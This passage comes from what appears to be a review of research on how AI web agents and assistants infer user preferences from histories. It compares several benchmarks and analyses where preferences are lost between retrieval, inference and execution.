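| Several websites, Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3% | 27.1% |
| Several websites, Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9% | 20.4% |

On single-website tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose by 38 points when it was given the right sessions instead of having to search for them. It still failed 15.5 per cent of tasks, so stating the preference outright could have added at most 15.5 points. Searching therefore lowered its success rate more than twice as much as inference could have. Gemini 3 Flash lost 21 points to searching and up to 28 to inference, so either could have been the larger problem. On tasks that span several websites, most attempts failed even with the right sessions, and we can't divide those failures between inference and execution without a run in which the preference was stated.

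PersonaTrail probably understates the difficulty of inference. Each user has one fixed preference of each kind on each website, and the agent that generated the logs acted on that preference in every relevant session. Real behaviour is more likely to be inconsistent, as in the doctor example, where the pattern held in nine of eleven bookings. Choosing the sessions for the agent also does part of the inference for it, because the selection shows which actions are related.

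The length of the record may matter less with newer models. In the phone-app tests, Ning and colleagues usually gave the agent a user's entire history of 3,051 events, but they also tried smaller selections. Qwen3.8-27B got 35 per cent of the inferable details right without any history and 63 per cent with the 50 events that an embedding model rated closest to the request. It did about as well with the full history, although the effects of more evidence and more distraction could have cancelled each other out. Human reviewers had checked that the history supported a clear answer for every inferable detail, so missing evidence cannot explain the 37 per cent that the model still got wrong.

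## At which step is the preference lost?

An agent can lose a preference while it searches the user history, while it interprets what it finds or while it operates the website. For Persona2Web, Kim and colleagues read runs on level 2 requests that had lost personalisation points and attributed nearly half of one model's errors to retrieval. On AdaptArena, Shin and colleagues counted how many tasks were still on course after each step. Their agent usually found the right part of the history but lost most of the preferences afterwards.

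### Four kinds of error on Persona2Web

Kim and colleagues describe agents that repeat vague searches, invent preferences, fail at retrieval, or fail to use what they retrieved. The paper illustrates each failure with the log of one run.

The vague searches occurred when a user wanted to compare shore excursions for a cruise. The agent searched the history for the "user's usual shore excursion preferences" and got nothing useful, although the history contained the low-activity excursion described earlier. It found that entry only when it searched for the cruise itinerary. It then searched for activity type, activity level and price range, and learned that the user tends to spend $30 to $70 per person. It repeated this query almost word for word and got back family activities in East Nashville. It queried the history six times in all. Kim and colleagues blame the vagueness of the early query,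 but the agent also set the price filter to $50 and above, with no upper limit, just after finding the $30 to $70 range. Better queries would not have prevented that mistake.

An agent shopping for a computer monitor invented a preference. The user had asked for their usual specifications, their preferred condition and their "review threshold", the lowest customer rating they accept. The agent found that this user looks for open-box 4K monitors of 27 to 32 inches, but it found no minimum rating. It ticked "4 Stars & Up" anyway, reasoning that the user "likely wants well-reviewed products". According to Kim and colleagues, agents often invent preferences about ratings and prices, where they can assume by default that everyone wants high ratings and low prices.

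In the example of failed retrieval, a user wanted the standings and the week's schedule for "my NFL team and my MLB team". The agent identified the American football team as the Baltimore Ravens but found no baseball team, so it reported on the Ravens alone. Several entries in the history mention the Baltimore Orioles, but none describes them as the user's favourite team. Kim and colleagues conclude that this is why the retriever missed the connection.

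In the last log, the agent had established that the user buys tickets on SeatGeek, likes seats in the lower bowl and looks for concerts in Los Angeles. While looking for concerts in the user's preferred genre, it searched SeatGeek for two artists without setting the city, and stopped after reporting that neither had a concert in Los Angeles. The agent did not recognise that it needed to apply the location preference before searching.

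Agents that rank items for a user neglect known preferences in a similar way. *PMRecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, examines 125 failures, 25 from each of five models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the records and marked the first decisive error in each. In most cases, the agent read the request correctly but then ranked the candidates by the request alone, giving the user's preferences too little weight. Some agents noted that their ranking conflicted with the user's preferences but left it unchanged. These agents do not navigate websites, so difficulty with filters and buttons cannot explain why they neglect preferences.

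### No category for a wrong inference

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the backbone model, failed retrieval accounted for nearly half of the personalisation errors on Persona2Web. The proportion may differ for other models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest preference score of the five models in every configuration Kim and colleagues tested.

The label "retrieval" also covers more than searching. The four kinds of error don't include wrong inference, where the agent finds the right entries but draws the wrong conclusion from them, or none at all, so such errors must be counted under another heading. The scoring rules don't separate retrieval from inference either, because the judge looks for the correct value in the generator's answers, after the generator has interpreted the entries. If the retriever finds everything but the generator misreads it, the agent still loses the retrieval points.

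The Orioles case may be an example. The generator answered that there was "no explicit mention" of a favourite baseball team. In the concert log, it gave nearly the same answer about the user's favourite genre, but then named two artists the user had looked up. It therefore had relevant entries in that run but did not infer a genre from them. It may have done the same with the Orioles, but the published log doesn't list the entries the retriever returned, so a reader cannot tell whether the search or the inference failed. The figure of nearly half is therefore best read as covering both kinds of failure.

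### One recorded session for each preference

AdaptArena, published in September 2026, allows a closer count because each preference appears in one known place. Shin and colleagues invented ten users and gave each twelve preferences, one of each type. One user cycles, eats vegan food, buys the brand Hebhac Herbs, reads a film forum and saves products to a wishlist instead of the shopping cart. The twelve also include plain facts about the user, such as phone model and home county.

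To create the history, Shin and colleagues had a language model, Qwen-3-VL-32B-Thinking, carry out one task for each preference. Each request stated the preference outright. For example, one said that the user only buys Sephora products and wants a powder brush in the cart. The benchmark stores the resulting 120 sessions as sequences of screenshots. Of these sessions, 89 took fewer than ten steps, but 13 ran to the maximum of 31.

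The 480 test tasks leave out the user preferences they depend on. Half depend on one preference and half on two. In one task, a user asks the agent to "save" an anti-chafing balm, and the agent has to know whether that means adding it to the wishlist or the cart. In another, a user asks how long it takes to walk to a school "from here", so the agent has to know the user's location.

The agents work on WebArena's replicas of a shop, a forum and a map service, so every run starts from the same pages, which live sites cannot guarantee. When Kim and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on Persona2Web after three months, its success rate had dropped from 13 to about 2 per cent, although its personalisation and intent scores had risen. They do not explain the drop.

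### From screenshots to a sentence

Shin and colleagues built an agent that handles the history in separate stages. It first uses CLIP, an embedding model for images and text, to compare the text of the task with every screenshot in the user's twelve sessions and find the most similar screenshot. It keeps the session containing that screenshot from the start up to the match and discards the rest of the session. Then it sets the session aside and repeats the search among the other eleven.

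GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, receives the two shortened sessions and is told to write one first-person sentence about what the user prefers, using only what the images show. The agent adds this sentence to the task and passes both to the backbone model, which has up to 30 steps to complete the task. The backbone works from the page's accessibility tree and never receives the history itself.

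Shin and colleagues tested six backbone models: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Qwen-3.5-27B and Qwen-3-VL-32B-Thinking. Besides the program that checks the result, they used an LLM judge to decide from screenshots of each run whether the agent had followed the user's preference. The judge's verdicts on 90 runs agreed well with those of two members of the research team.

### How many tasks survive each step

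The agent retrieved the right session in 71.88 per cent of tasks. Picking two of the twelve sessions at random would succeed in about 17 per cent, so the search works fairly well. But the agent's behaviour matched the preference in only 22.5 to 29.8 per cent of tasks, depending on the backbone, and it completed 10.4 to 15.6 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

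| Outcome with Gemini 3 Pro | Tasks out of 480 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the right session | 345 | 71.88% |
| Its behaviour matches the preference | 133 | 27.71% |
| Its behaviour matches and the task succeeds | 63 | 13.1% |
| The task succeeds, with or without a match | 75 | 15.62% |

The third row is 27.71 per cent multiplied by 47.37 per cent, the success rate among runs whose behaviour matched the preference. The remaining 12 successes came from runs that, according to the judge, did not follow the preference. An agent can sort a list the wrong way and still find the right product at the top, and the judge may have been wrong in some cases.

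Retrieval failed in 135 tasks. In at least 212 others, the agent had the right session but did not act on the preference. In a further 70 runs, the agent followed the preference but failed to complete the task. On these figures, the preference is most often lost between retrieval and action.

Retrieval may still cause some of that loss, because the measure covers only whether the agent picked the right session. The agent passes GPT-5-nano the screenshots up to the one that best matches the task. If a user opens a list of products and then sorts it, the unsorted list may be the best match, so GPT-5-nano receives no screenshot of the sorting. Shin and colleagues would count this as a successful retrieval even though the evidence is missing.

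The judge's score also combines two steps, because the judge rates what the agent did on the site and not the sentence that GPT-5-nano wrote. A run counts as a mismatch whether the sentence was wrong or the sentence was correct but the agent got stuck before applying it.

### When the agent is told the preference

Shin and colleagues also ran the agents without any history and with written preferences. The best success rate in each condition shows how much depends on the agent knowing what the user wants:

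| What the agent receives | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 9.2% |
| Two retrieved sessions | 15.62% |
| The full profile of twelve preferences | 68.33% |
| Only the preference or preferences the task needs | 82.92% |

The retrieved sessions added only about six points to the best result without them. Writing the preferences down added far more, even when the agent had to choose among twelve of them.

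Even with the user's full profile, agents can misjudge which preferences matter. One agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but it also sorted the products in the user's preferred order, which changed the ranking and led to a wrong answer. Another, looking for a USB mouse, ignored the user's preference for gaming products and applied a general filter instead.

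Shin and colleagues conclude from the 47.37 per cent that execution is a major obstacle even after the agent has inferred the preference correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, they attribute 31 of the 70 failures to the agent not stopping when it should, 19 to looping and 15 to failed clicks or other actions. With GPT-5-mini, failed actions were the most common cause, at 47 per cent. In one run, an agent could not get the first product because, according to its own output, "the previous click attempts failed".

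The best agent completed 82.92 per cent of all tasks when it was told the relevant preference. At that rate, about 110 of Gemini 3 Pro's 133 matching runs would have succeeded, but only 63 did. The matching runs should, if anything, have been easier than average, because they include many tasks about locations and phones and few about sorting. Difficulty operating the site can therefore explain only about a third of the 70 failures.

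The wording of the inferred preference could explain some of the others. GPT-5-nano's sentence might be only partly right, or might include habits irrelevant to the task, and an agent that is unsure what to look for may well keep checking pages instead of stopping. The judge may also have been lenient, because it was instructed to assess whether the agent "generally" followed the preference and to overlook minor deviations. Shin and colleagues could test these explanations by comparing each matching run with the run of the same task in which the agent received the true preference. If the agent succeeds only with the true preference, the inferred sentence probably caused the failure.

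### Preferences that are hard to see in a screenshot

The losses differ greatly between types of preference. Each type has 20 tasks that depend on it alone. The table gives the share of these in which the agent retrieved the right session, and the share in which its behaviour matched the preference, averaged over Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5-27B:

| Type of preference | Right session retrieved | Behaviour matches |
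|---|---|---|
| Location | 100% | 75.0% |
| Phone model | 100% | 70.0% |
| Brand | 100% | 48.3% |
| Favourite forum | 100% | 28.3% |
| Order of forum posts | 90% | 0.0% |
| Product filtering | 75% | 3.3% |
| Product sorting | 35% | 1.7% |
| Wishlist or cart | 5% | 63.3% |

A location or a phone model tends to appear on the page as text because the user types it into a search box, but a sorting preference may change only a small menu and the order of the items. Filtering is also easy to misread. One user prefers to narrow health and household products to the category "Health Care", and the recorded session shows the user opening that category and looking at the first product. The images alone don't rule out that the user just needed something from that category that day.

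Shin and colleagues interpret product filtering as a case where the agent finds the session but cannot use it. For the choice between wishlist and cart, by contrast, they write that the agent rarely finds the session, but when it does, it follows the preference 63.3 per cent of the time.

The figures do not support the second half of this contrast. A retrieval rate of 5 per cent is one task in 20, or three runs across the three models, while 63.3 per cent is 38 runs out of 60. In at least 35 of those 38 runs, the agent must have matched the preference without retrieving the right session. There are only two possible answers, and an agent that always uses the cart will match every user who prefers the cart. Guessing explains the high score better than skill in using the session does, so some of the matches in the overall figure of 22.5 to 29.8 per cent also did not depend on the user's history.

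The filtering result is more informative because an agent is unlikely to guess the right subcategory. But the agent may not have received the screenshot that showed the filter, so the result does not prove that GPT-5-nano saw the evidence and misread it.

### When a task needs two preferences

Success rates fall sharply when a task depends on two preferences. Gemini 3 Pro drops from 22.92 to 8.33 per cent and GPT-5.4 from 20.42 to 5 per cent. Shin and colleagues list results by site for three models, none of which completed any forum task with two preferences.

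Some runs combined two preferences correctly. In one, a user who lives in Lucas County, Ohio, and travels by car asked how long a journey would take. The agent chose driving, and when the map failed to detect the user's location, it entered Lucas County.

Agents' failures on individual preferences are a simpler explanation for the drop, and fit the figures at least as well as Shin and colleagues' interpretation that agents struggle to reason about several preferences together. When tested on one preference at a time, agents matched the means of transport in 35 per cent of tasks and the location in 75 per cent. If the two were independent, agents would match both in about 26 per cent of tasks, but they did so in 33 to 40 per cent. Combining these two preferences evidently caused no extra difficulty. The forum tasks pair a favourite forum with an order of posts. No agent got the order right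 even on its own, so failure on the pair was to be expected.

Retrieval is also harder when a task involves two preferences, because the agent keeps only two sessions and both have to be the right ones. The reported retrieval rate for these tasks is 66.25 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for tasks with a single preference. But the definition of a successful retrieval refers to only one session per task, so the rate may include tasks in which the agent found just one of the two sessions it needed.

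### Using another user's history

The sessions could help an agent without revealing anything about the user, for example by showing how the shop's menus work. To check this, Shin and colleagues gave agents the sessions of a different user whose preferences contradicted the right user's as strongly as possible.

| Backbone model | Right user's sessions | Another user's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.62% | 7.50% |
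| GPT-5-mini | 11.67% | 7.71% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 11.04% | 8.96% |

When given the wrong user's history, all three models fell to about the level that agents reach without any history. Gemini 3 Pro dropped by about 39 tasks, far more than chance would produce, so its gain came from information about the right user. Qwen-3.5-27B had gained little from the right history, so it dropped by only ten tasks, which could be chance.

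### A small model and a single piece of evidence

GPT-5-nano inferred the preference for all six backbone models, and the retrieval step was the same for each. Comparing them therefore mostly shows how well each one carries out a task when given GPT-5-nano's sentence describing the preference. It cannot show whether GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro would have understood the screenshots better than GPT-5-nano did. This may also be why the share of matching behaviour varies so little between backbones of very different sizes.

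Human readers did much better with the same recordings, recovering 103 of the 120 preferences (85.83 per cent). Most sessions therefore contain enough evidence for a careful reader to recognise the preference, but about one in seven does not. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour matched the preference in at most 39 per cent of the tasks for which the agent had retrieved the right session. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the agent also had to act on what it had inferred.

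With one session per preference, an agent cannot look for repetition. In the doctor example, the agent could at least count how many of the eleven bookings were with women. An AdaptArena user sorts products by price once, and the answer key treats this as a lasting habit. A cautious reader could reasonably decline to infer a habit from one session. On the other hand, the model that recorded the sessions had been told to obey the preference, so the history contains none of the exceptions and changes of mind that real users would leave. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that real histories are more ambiguous and less consistent than theirs.

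### Supplying the missing piece

Retrieval appears to be a bigger problem in Persona2Web's error count than in AdaptArena's figures, probably in part because the histories differ in size. Finding a handful of entries among Persona2Web's 2,000 is much harder than finding one session among AdaptArena's twelve. The way a user reveals a preference also matters, as an experiment with chat assistants shows.

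Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether assistants with a memory act on what they remember. They worked each of 1,000 preferences, from 50 invented users, into three versions of a conversation. In the first, the user states the preference, for example by mentioning hay fever. In the second, it comes up in passing, in an email that the user wants polished. In the third, the user never mentions an allergy, but describes sneezing on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness. The assistant later has to answer a direct question, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies, and help with a task in which the preference matters, such as planning a spring picnic.

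In 722 cases, an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini and the memory system Mem0 correctly answered the direct question about a preference but ignored that preference in the task. Feng and colleagues repeated these tasks, first giving the assistant the passage of conversation that contained the preference. If it now took the preference into account, they classed the original error as a retrieval failure. If it did not, they gave it the preference in plain words. They concluded that the assistant had failed to understand the passage if it then succeeded, and that it could not apply even a stated preference if it failed again.

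| How the user revealed the preference | Retrieval | Understanding | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied it | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |

When the user had stated the preference, the assistant most often failed because it did not retrieve the passage. Most failures on implied preferences remained even when the assistant had the passage. The share of failures in applying the preference hardly changed between the two cases. The result for implied preferences agrees with AdaptArena, where the preferences are also implicit and most of the loss comes after retrieval.

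However, "understanding" may be too broad a word for what went wrong. The assistant had already answered a direct question about each of these preferences, so it could produce them when asked. But it often failed to recognise, without being asked, that an allergy matters when planning a picnic. Ning and colleagues similarly distinguish, for phone apps, between preferences that an agent never recognises as relevant and those it recognises but infers wrongly.

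These proportions may not apply to current web agents. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and each preference appeared in a single passage with little competing evidence. The users also revealed their preferences in conversation, where even hints are in words, while a web agent often has only a record of clicks and purchases. But the method would transfer directly. AdaptArena already includes runs in which the agent receives the preference in words. It would need only one more condition, in which GPT-5-nano receives the complete relevant session, to separate retrieval failures from inference failures.

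## Could an agent simply count what the user does most often?

AdaptArena's histories show each preference in a single session, so an agent has no repetition to count. In PersonaTrail, published in July 2026, each user acts on the same preference several times, so an agent could skip the inference and take whatever the user did most often. Yang and colleagues tested this method, and it found the right preference only 6.9 per cent of the time on requests that involve one website. The most frequent actions in a browsing history are clicks on search buttons, menus and cookie banners.

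### How PersonaTrail plants a preference

PersonaTrail has 2,524 requests on 317 websites, including the BBC, Goodreads and Spotify. Its 200 invented users come from PersonaHub, a public collection of short character descriptions. The language model Qwen3.6-27B extracted each user's age, job, location and hobbies, and chose websites the user might visit.

An agent built on the same model then explored each site for tasks that a user could repeat with different items. It wrote each task as a template, such as "Find the (Genre) movie titled (Movie_Title) and view its details". The genre is the preference, which stays fixed, and the title is the target, which changes.

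To create the history, the agent chose a genre that suited the user and was available on the site, such as mystery. It clicked "Mystery" on the live site, picked a film and stopped at the film's page. Yang and colleagues had it repeat this for five to eight different films. A registry fixed the genre after the first choice, so this user never looks for comedies on that site. The log contains the time, page address, element and action for each step.

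An agent can identify the preference only if the targets change between sessions. In a single session, the user clicks "Mystery" and then a title, and either could be what they would want again. Over six sessions, the genre stays the same while the title changes each time.

The agent also had instructions to leave a visible trace of the preference by clicking a matching category or filter, opening an address that contained the preference, or typing it into a search box. It was not allowed to search for the film by title alone. An automatic check discarded sessions without such a trace, and Yang and colleagues reviewed the remaining data by hand. Presumably because of this screening, some preferences ended up with fewer than five sessions, including one published example with four.

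### Inferring a preference and finding a page again

For each template, Yang and colleagues wrote two kinds of request. One depends on a preference, as in "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". The other refers to a particular past session, as in "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday", and the agent has to return to the exact page the user viewed.

Counting cannot help with the recipe, because the user may have opened it only once. The recipe is also harder to search for than a preference, which shows up in several sessions, so finding one or two of them may be enough. The recipe appears in only one session, and the request identifies it mainly by its date, which an embedding model built to compare meanings may not match well.

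The results fit this explanation. Agents that searched the raw logs with an embedding model succeeded in about half of the single-website preference tasks. On single-website tasks that required finding a past page, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in only 16.4 per cent and Qwen3.6-27B in 20.8 per cent. When given the right session, they returned to the page in 64.6 and 61.3 per cent of tasks, respectively.

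### The counting test

Yang and colleagues tested counting separately from navigation. Their program received a user's entire history as text, including page addresses, the labels of clicked elements and anything the user typed, and returned the most frequent value. They marked the answer correct if it matched the planted preference, ignoring minor formatting differences.

The program then received only the sessions relevant to the request, and after that it was also given the type of preference, such as genre. For comparison, Qwen3.6-27B read the entire history and had to name the preference without either kind of help.

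| Method | What it receives | One website | Several websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Entire history | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Counting | Relevant sessions | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Counting | Relevant sessions and type of preference | 86.0% | 77.6% |
| Language model | Entire history | 61.9% | 67.0% |

A simple count can rank routine actions above a user's preferences. Suppose a user has 31 sessions, six of them on a film site, and clicks "Mystery" once in each of those six. The same user clicks "Search" in 15 sessions across all the sites and accepts cookies in ten. Counting the sessions in which each action occurs ranks "Search" first and "Mystery" third.

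Restricting the count to the six film sessions removes most, but not all, of the irrelevant clicks. If the user clicks "Search" twice in some of these sessions, it still has a higher count than "Mystery". Yang and colleagues report that interface clicks caused most of the remaining errors.

A user can also have several preferences on the same site. One PersonaTrail user repeatedly clicks both "Mystery" and "Ratings>6.0", a filter for films rated above six. The correct choice is "Mystery" if the request mentions the user's favourite genre, and the filter if it mentions their usual standard for ratings. The user may click both equally often, so the program cannot choose between them by counting clicks. Once it identifies that the request concerns a genre, it can ignore both the rating filter and the search button.

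### How fair is the test to counting?

The 6.9 per cent figure understates how well counting could work. The program ignores the request, so it gives the same answer to every request from the same user. Each user has on average between seven and eight single-website preference requests, mostly about different preferences, so one fixed answer could be right only about 13 per cent of the time. Users with multi-website tasks have about five such requests each, which may be why the program did better on those tasks.

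The 41.4 per cent figure is a fairer measure, since any sensible method would first look for sessions related to the request. A better program could also ignore labels that appear on most websites, much as search engines give little weight to very common words. If interface clicks caused more than half of the errors, and the right preference came second in those cases, this filter would raise the result to about 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not test this filter. Their test rules out counting raw clicks, but a slightly more careful count might do well once the relevant sessions are known.

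Counting works well on some real records. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of predicting a shopper's next basket from past ones, using three sets of real purchase data. In many settings, listing the shopper's most frequent purchases, sometimes topped up with generally popular items, beat deep-learning methods.

Purchase records suit counting because every entry is something the shopper bought, with no clicks on cookie banners to outnumber the purchases. Shoppers also buy the same things again. In data from the grocery service Instacart, about 60 per cent of the items in the baskets to be predicted were repeat purchases. In data from a Chinese grocery store, only 19 per cent were, and a list of past purchases does not contain the other 81 per cent. PersonaTrail is closer to the second case, because the user typically wants another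 film in the same genre. The agent has to count genres instead of films, and must first recognise which clicks indicate a genre.

### Most of the work is deciding what is relevant

On single-website requests, supplying the relevant sessions raised the counting program's accuracy by 34.5 points. Also supplying the type of preference raised it another 44.6 points, to 86 per cent, although the program contains no information about films or books. In PersonaTrail, then, the main difficulty in inferring a preference is deciding which sessions and actions are relevant. Working out the answer from those actions is easy because the registry makes them consistent.

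Some of the remaining 14 per cent may be due to differences in wording. For example, the automatic check accepted a click on "Biology" as evidence of a preference for science, but a program that counts labels would answer "Biology" and be marked wrong.

The language model had to decide for itself what was relevant, and it still missed more than a third of the single-website preferences. An agent built on the same model completed 84.5 per cent of single-website tasks when given the relevant sessions, so the model probably had more trouble finding those sessions in a full history than interpreting them.

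This comparison is approximate because the scoring differs. The counting test requires the exact value, so "detective stories" would be wrong if the answer is "Mystery". In the full task, an LLM judge decides whether the agent's reasoning or final page reflects the preference, and would probably accept a detective film. Running the language model on the relevant sessions and scoring it by exact match would show how much of the difference remains.

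The model also had an advantage over the counting program because it could use the wording of the request. "The genre I usually enjoy" shows that the preference is for a genre. Other requests are less helpful. One asks for an article "in my area of interest", and the planted answer is "Moloco Ads", a category on an advertising company's blog. This hardly seems like a personal taste, and an agent could reasonably look for a broader interest.

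### Any book instead of the right one

Agents without the user's history can often do what the request literally asks. Yang and colleagues measured this by giving an LLM judge the final page and the request with the preference removed. If the user wanted a book in their usual genre, a page about any book was enough. To succeed at the full task, the agent also had to visit the user's usual website and apply the right preference.

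The table gives the results for single-website preference tasks without any history:

| Backbone model | Completes the generic task | Visits the right website | Applies the preference | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.3% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.8% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
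| Gemma 3 27B | 46.8% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.5% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The two best models found a page that met the generic request in about four out of five tasks, but almost never found one that suited the user. A benchmark that scored only the generic task would rate them highly. They can evidently operate most of the sites they choose, so their failures on the full task come mainly from missing information.

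A real user might not care which site a mystery film comes from, so the website requirement may make success harder than it needs to be. But dropping the requirement would not change the result much, because even the best agent applied the right preference in only 8.9 per cent of tasks and could not succeed in more than that.

On tasks that span two or three websites, missing information is only part of the problem. Without a history, the six models completed between 7.9 and 36.4 per cent of the generic tasks, so most attempts would have failed even if the user had no preferences.

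### Do the histories resemble real browsing?

Yang and colleagues compared PersonaTrail's sessions with real ones from a dataset of 443,652 sessions, recorded at a fashion shop over two months in 2018. *Shopper intent prediction from clickstream e-commerce data with minimal browsing information* (Requena, Cassani and colleagues, 2020) had used the same dataset to predict purchases. Excluding one-click visits, the median real session had 8 events, compared with 9 in PersonaTrail. Shoppers returned to an already viewed page in 71.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 73.4 per cent for PersonaTrail's agent.

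These figures show that the sessions have a realistic length and shape, but not whether the preferences are realistic. Requena and colleagues gave users random identifiers that do not link one session to the next, so nobody can tell whether a shopper who looked at red shoes in one session did so again a week later. The sessions also end differently from real visits, since only about 2 per cent of the shop's sessions included a purchase, while every PersonaTrail session ends on the page the agent set out to find.

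The second comparison covers whole histories. In PersonaTrail, 68.2 per cent of page visits are revisits, within the range of 58 to 81 per cent that Yang and colleagues cite for real users. That range depends on what counts as the same page. In *Web Page Revisitation Revisited*, Obendorf, Weinreich and colleagues (2007) recorded the browsing of 25 people for between 52 and 195 days and found that revisits averaged only 45.6 per cent. They traced the 81 per cent to an earlier study that had cut off the end of each address, so that all searches on a search engine counted as one page. When they shortened the addresses in their own data in a similar way, their average rose to 69.4 per cent. PersonaTrail's figure is therefore typical if pages are matched by shortened address, but high if they are matched by full address.

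The histories are also short. A PersonaTrail user with single-website tasks has 31 sessions of about eight steps, or roughly 255 steps in all. Participants in the study by Obendorf and colleagues visited about 90 pages per active day, and at that rate 255 steps is less than three days of browsing. An agent with access to months of real browsing would have to exclude far more irrelevant material, although it might also find more evidence of strong habits.

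The least realistic feature is the rule that each user has one unchanging preference of each kind on a site. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Interest Recommendation*, survey research based on the opposite assumption. A film viewer may like romance, comedy and science fiction at once, and a sports enthusiast may prefer water sports in summer and skiing in winter. For the film viewer, "the genre I usually enjoy" has several defensible answers, and the one watched most often may be wrong on a given evening.

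Real logs also depend on what a website shows its users. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a jazz lover whose music service recommends only pop, so the log contains no jazz. PersonaTrail avoids this problem because its agent looked for the planted preference every time.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that each preference is single and stable and that the user profiles are synthetic. They chose synthetic users partly to avoid the privacy risks of collecting real browsing histories. Single, stable preferences give every request one correct answer, which makes scoring possible. Counting scored 86 per cent with full help and the language model scored 61.9 per cent, but both scores would probably be lower for users with mixed tastes.

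## Does the gap appear in the histories of real shoppers?

Persona2Web, AdaptArena and PersonaTrail all use invented users, but *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from PersonaTrail's) uses the logs of real shoppers. Language models did much worse with the shoppers' vague early searches than with their precise later ones. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with inference, because shoppers also learn what they want while they shop.

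APeB gives the model a fixed list of products to rank. It does not test web navigation, so the model cannot fail because of a lost filter or a missed click. In the basic version, the prompt lists past actions from the relevant product category first, so the model has little to search for. Its main task is to infer what the shopper wants and rank the products accordingly.

### From a shopping session to a test

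The logs come from a platform where people scroll through short videos and livestreams and can buy products they see there. Yang, Chen and colleagues selected sessions in which a user searched at least twice, looked at many products and bought one within 30 minutes. They included only users who had been active every day of the previous month, so these people are heavier users than most.

This left 5,648 sessions. Each comes with a user history covering up to 60 days before the first search. The histories average 187 actions, of which 82 involve products and 105 involve videos or livestreams. The average user had placed 18 orders.

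Each session provides a vague and a precise version of the same request. For the vague version, GPT-4.1 chose the earliest search that fitted the eventual purchase, and for the precise version, the last search that made the product type or its features explicit. In one session, the user began with "cloves, rosemary for haircare", which could mean raw ingredients, a shampoo or an oil, and later bought a rosemary hair growth oil. Human annotators checked 100 sessions and agreed with GPT-4.1 on both searches in 93 of them.

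The model then ranks the products that the user viewed in that session, about 14 on average. The user bought one of them, and at least nine of the others belong to the same category. The main measure, Hit@1, is the share of sessions in which the model ranks the purchased product first. Hit@5 is the share in which it ranks that product in the top five. Random ranking would score about 7 per cent on Hit@1 and about 35 per cent on Hit@5.

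### Vague and precise searches

The table gives Hit@1 for two OpenAI models. In the single-answer version, the model ranks the products straight away. In the multi-step version, it alternates between reasoning and looking up details of the products and the user's past actions.

| Model and method | Vague search | Precise search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single answer | 25.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2, multi-step | 26.2% | 43.3% |
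| GPT-5.5, single answer | 25.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.5, multi-step | 26.6% | 43.2% |

With single answers, both models lose about 12 points when the search is vague. Multi-step reasoning adds about six points for precise searches but only about one for vague ones.

This contrast does not hold for every model. Across the eight model configurations in the main experiment, multi-step reasoning added an average of 1.6 points for vague searches and 2.9 for precise ones. GPT-4.1 and the two configurations of GPT-5.2 account for the difference. The other five gained slightly more on vague searches (1.7 points) than on precise ones (1.2 points).

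The records of the multi-step runs suggest why looking things up helps so little when the search is vague. Three language models scored the entries that agents retrieved from the user history at 81 out of 100 for relevance to the agent's query, but only 49 for usefulness in identifying the purchase. Product details scored 68 for usefulness. About 86 per cent of all runs stopped after one round of reasoning, so agents rarely tried a better query. The usefulness score is strict, however, because the three models compared the entries with a description of the user's goal that GPT-4.1 had written knowing what the user bought.

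### What shoppers learn while they shop

The precise search comes later in the session, when the user may already have looked at several products. The person who typed "cloves, rosemary for haircare" may have first learned about hair growth oils from the results. In that case, the history could not have supplied the preference missing from the first search, because the user had not yet formed it.

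A comparison with people gives some idea of how much this matters. On 100 sessions, human evaluators with summaries of the user histories ranked the same products as GPT-5.2:

| Who ranks the products | Vague search | Precise search |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 38% |

Even with the precise search, careful human readers identified the purchase in only 40 of the 100 sessions. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, and a model that scores 38 per cent does almost as well as they did.

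People lost six points when the search was vague, while GPT-5.2 lost 13. If people lost those points because the information was missing, about half of the model's loss comes from failing to infer what a person could. But people beat GPT-5.2 on vague searches by only nine sessions, which could be partly chance. A larger human test would be the best way to find out how much of the gap a better model could close.

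### How much the user history helps

Yang, Chen and colleagues also removed the user history and compared the results with those of UniSAR, a recommender trained on records of what people search for and which recommended items they click (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). UniSAR represents each user, product and search word as a list of numbers and adjusts these during training until they predict people's choices. It also distinguishes users who keep searching from those who switch from recommendations to a search, because switching often means that the user now wants something else.

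| Model | Vague search: without → with history | Precise search: without → with history |
|---|---|---|
| UniSAR | 14.1% → 25.9% | 18.3% → 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% → 25.6% | 33.4% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% → 22.7% | 30.4% → 35.8% |

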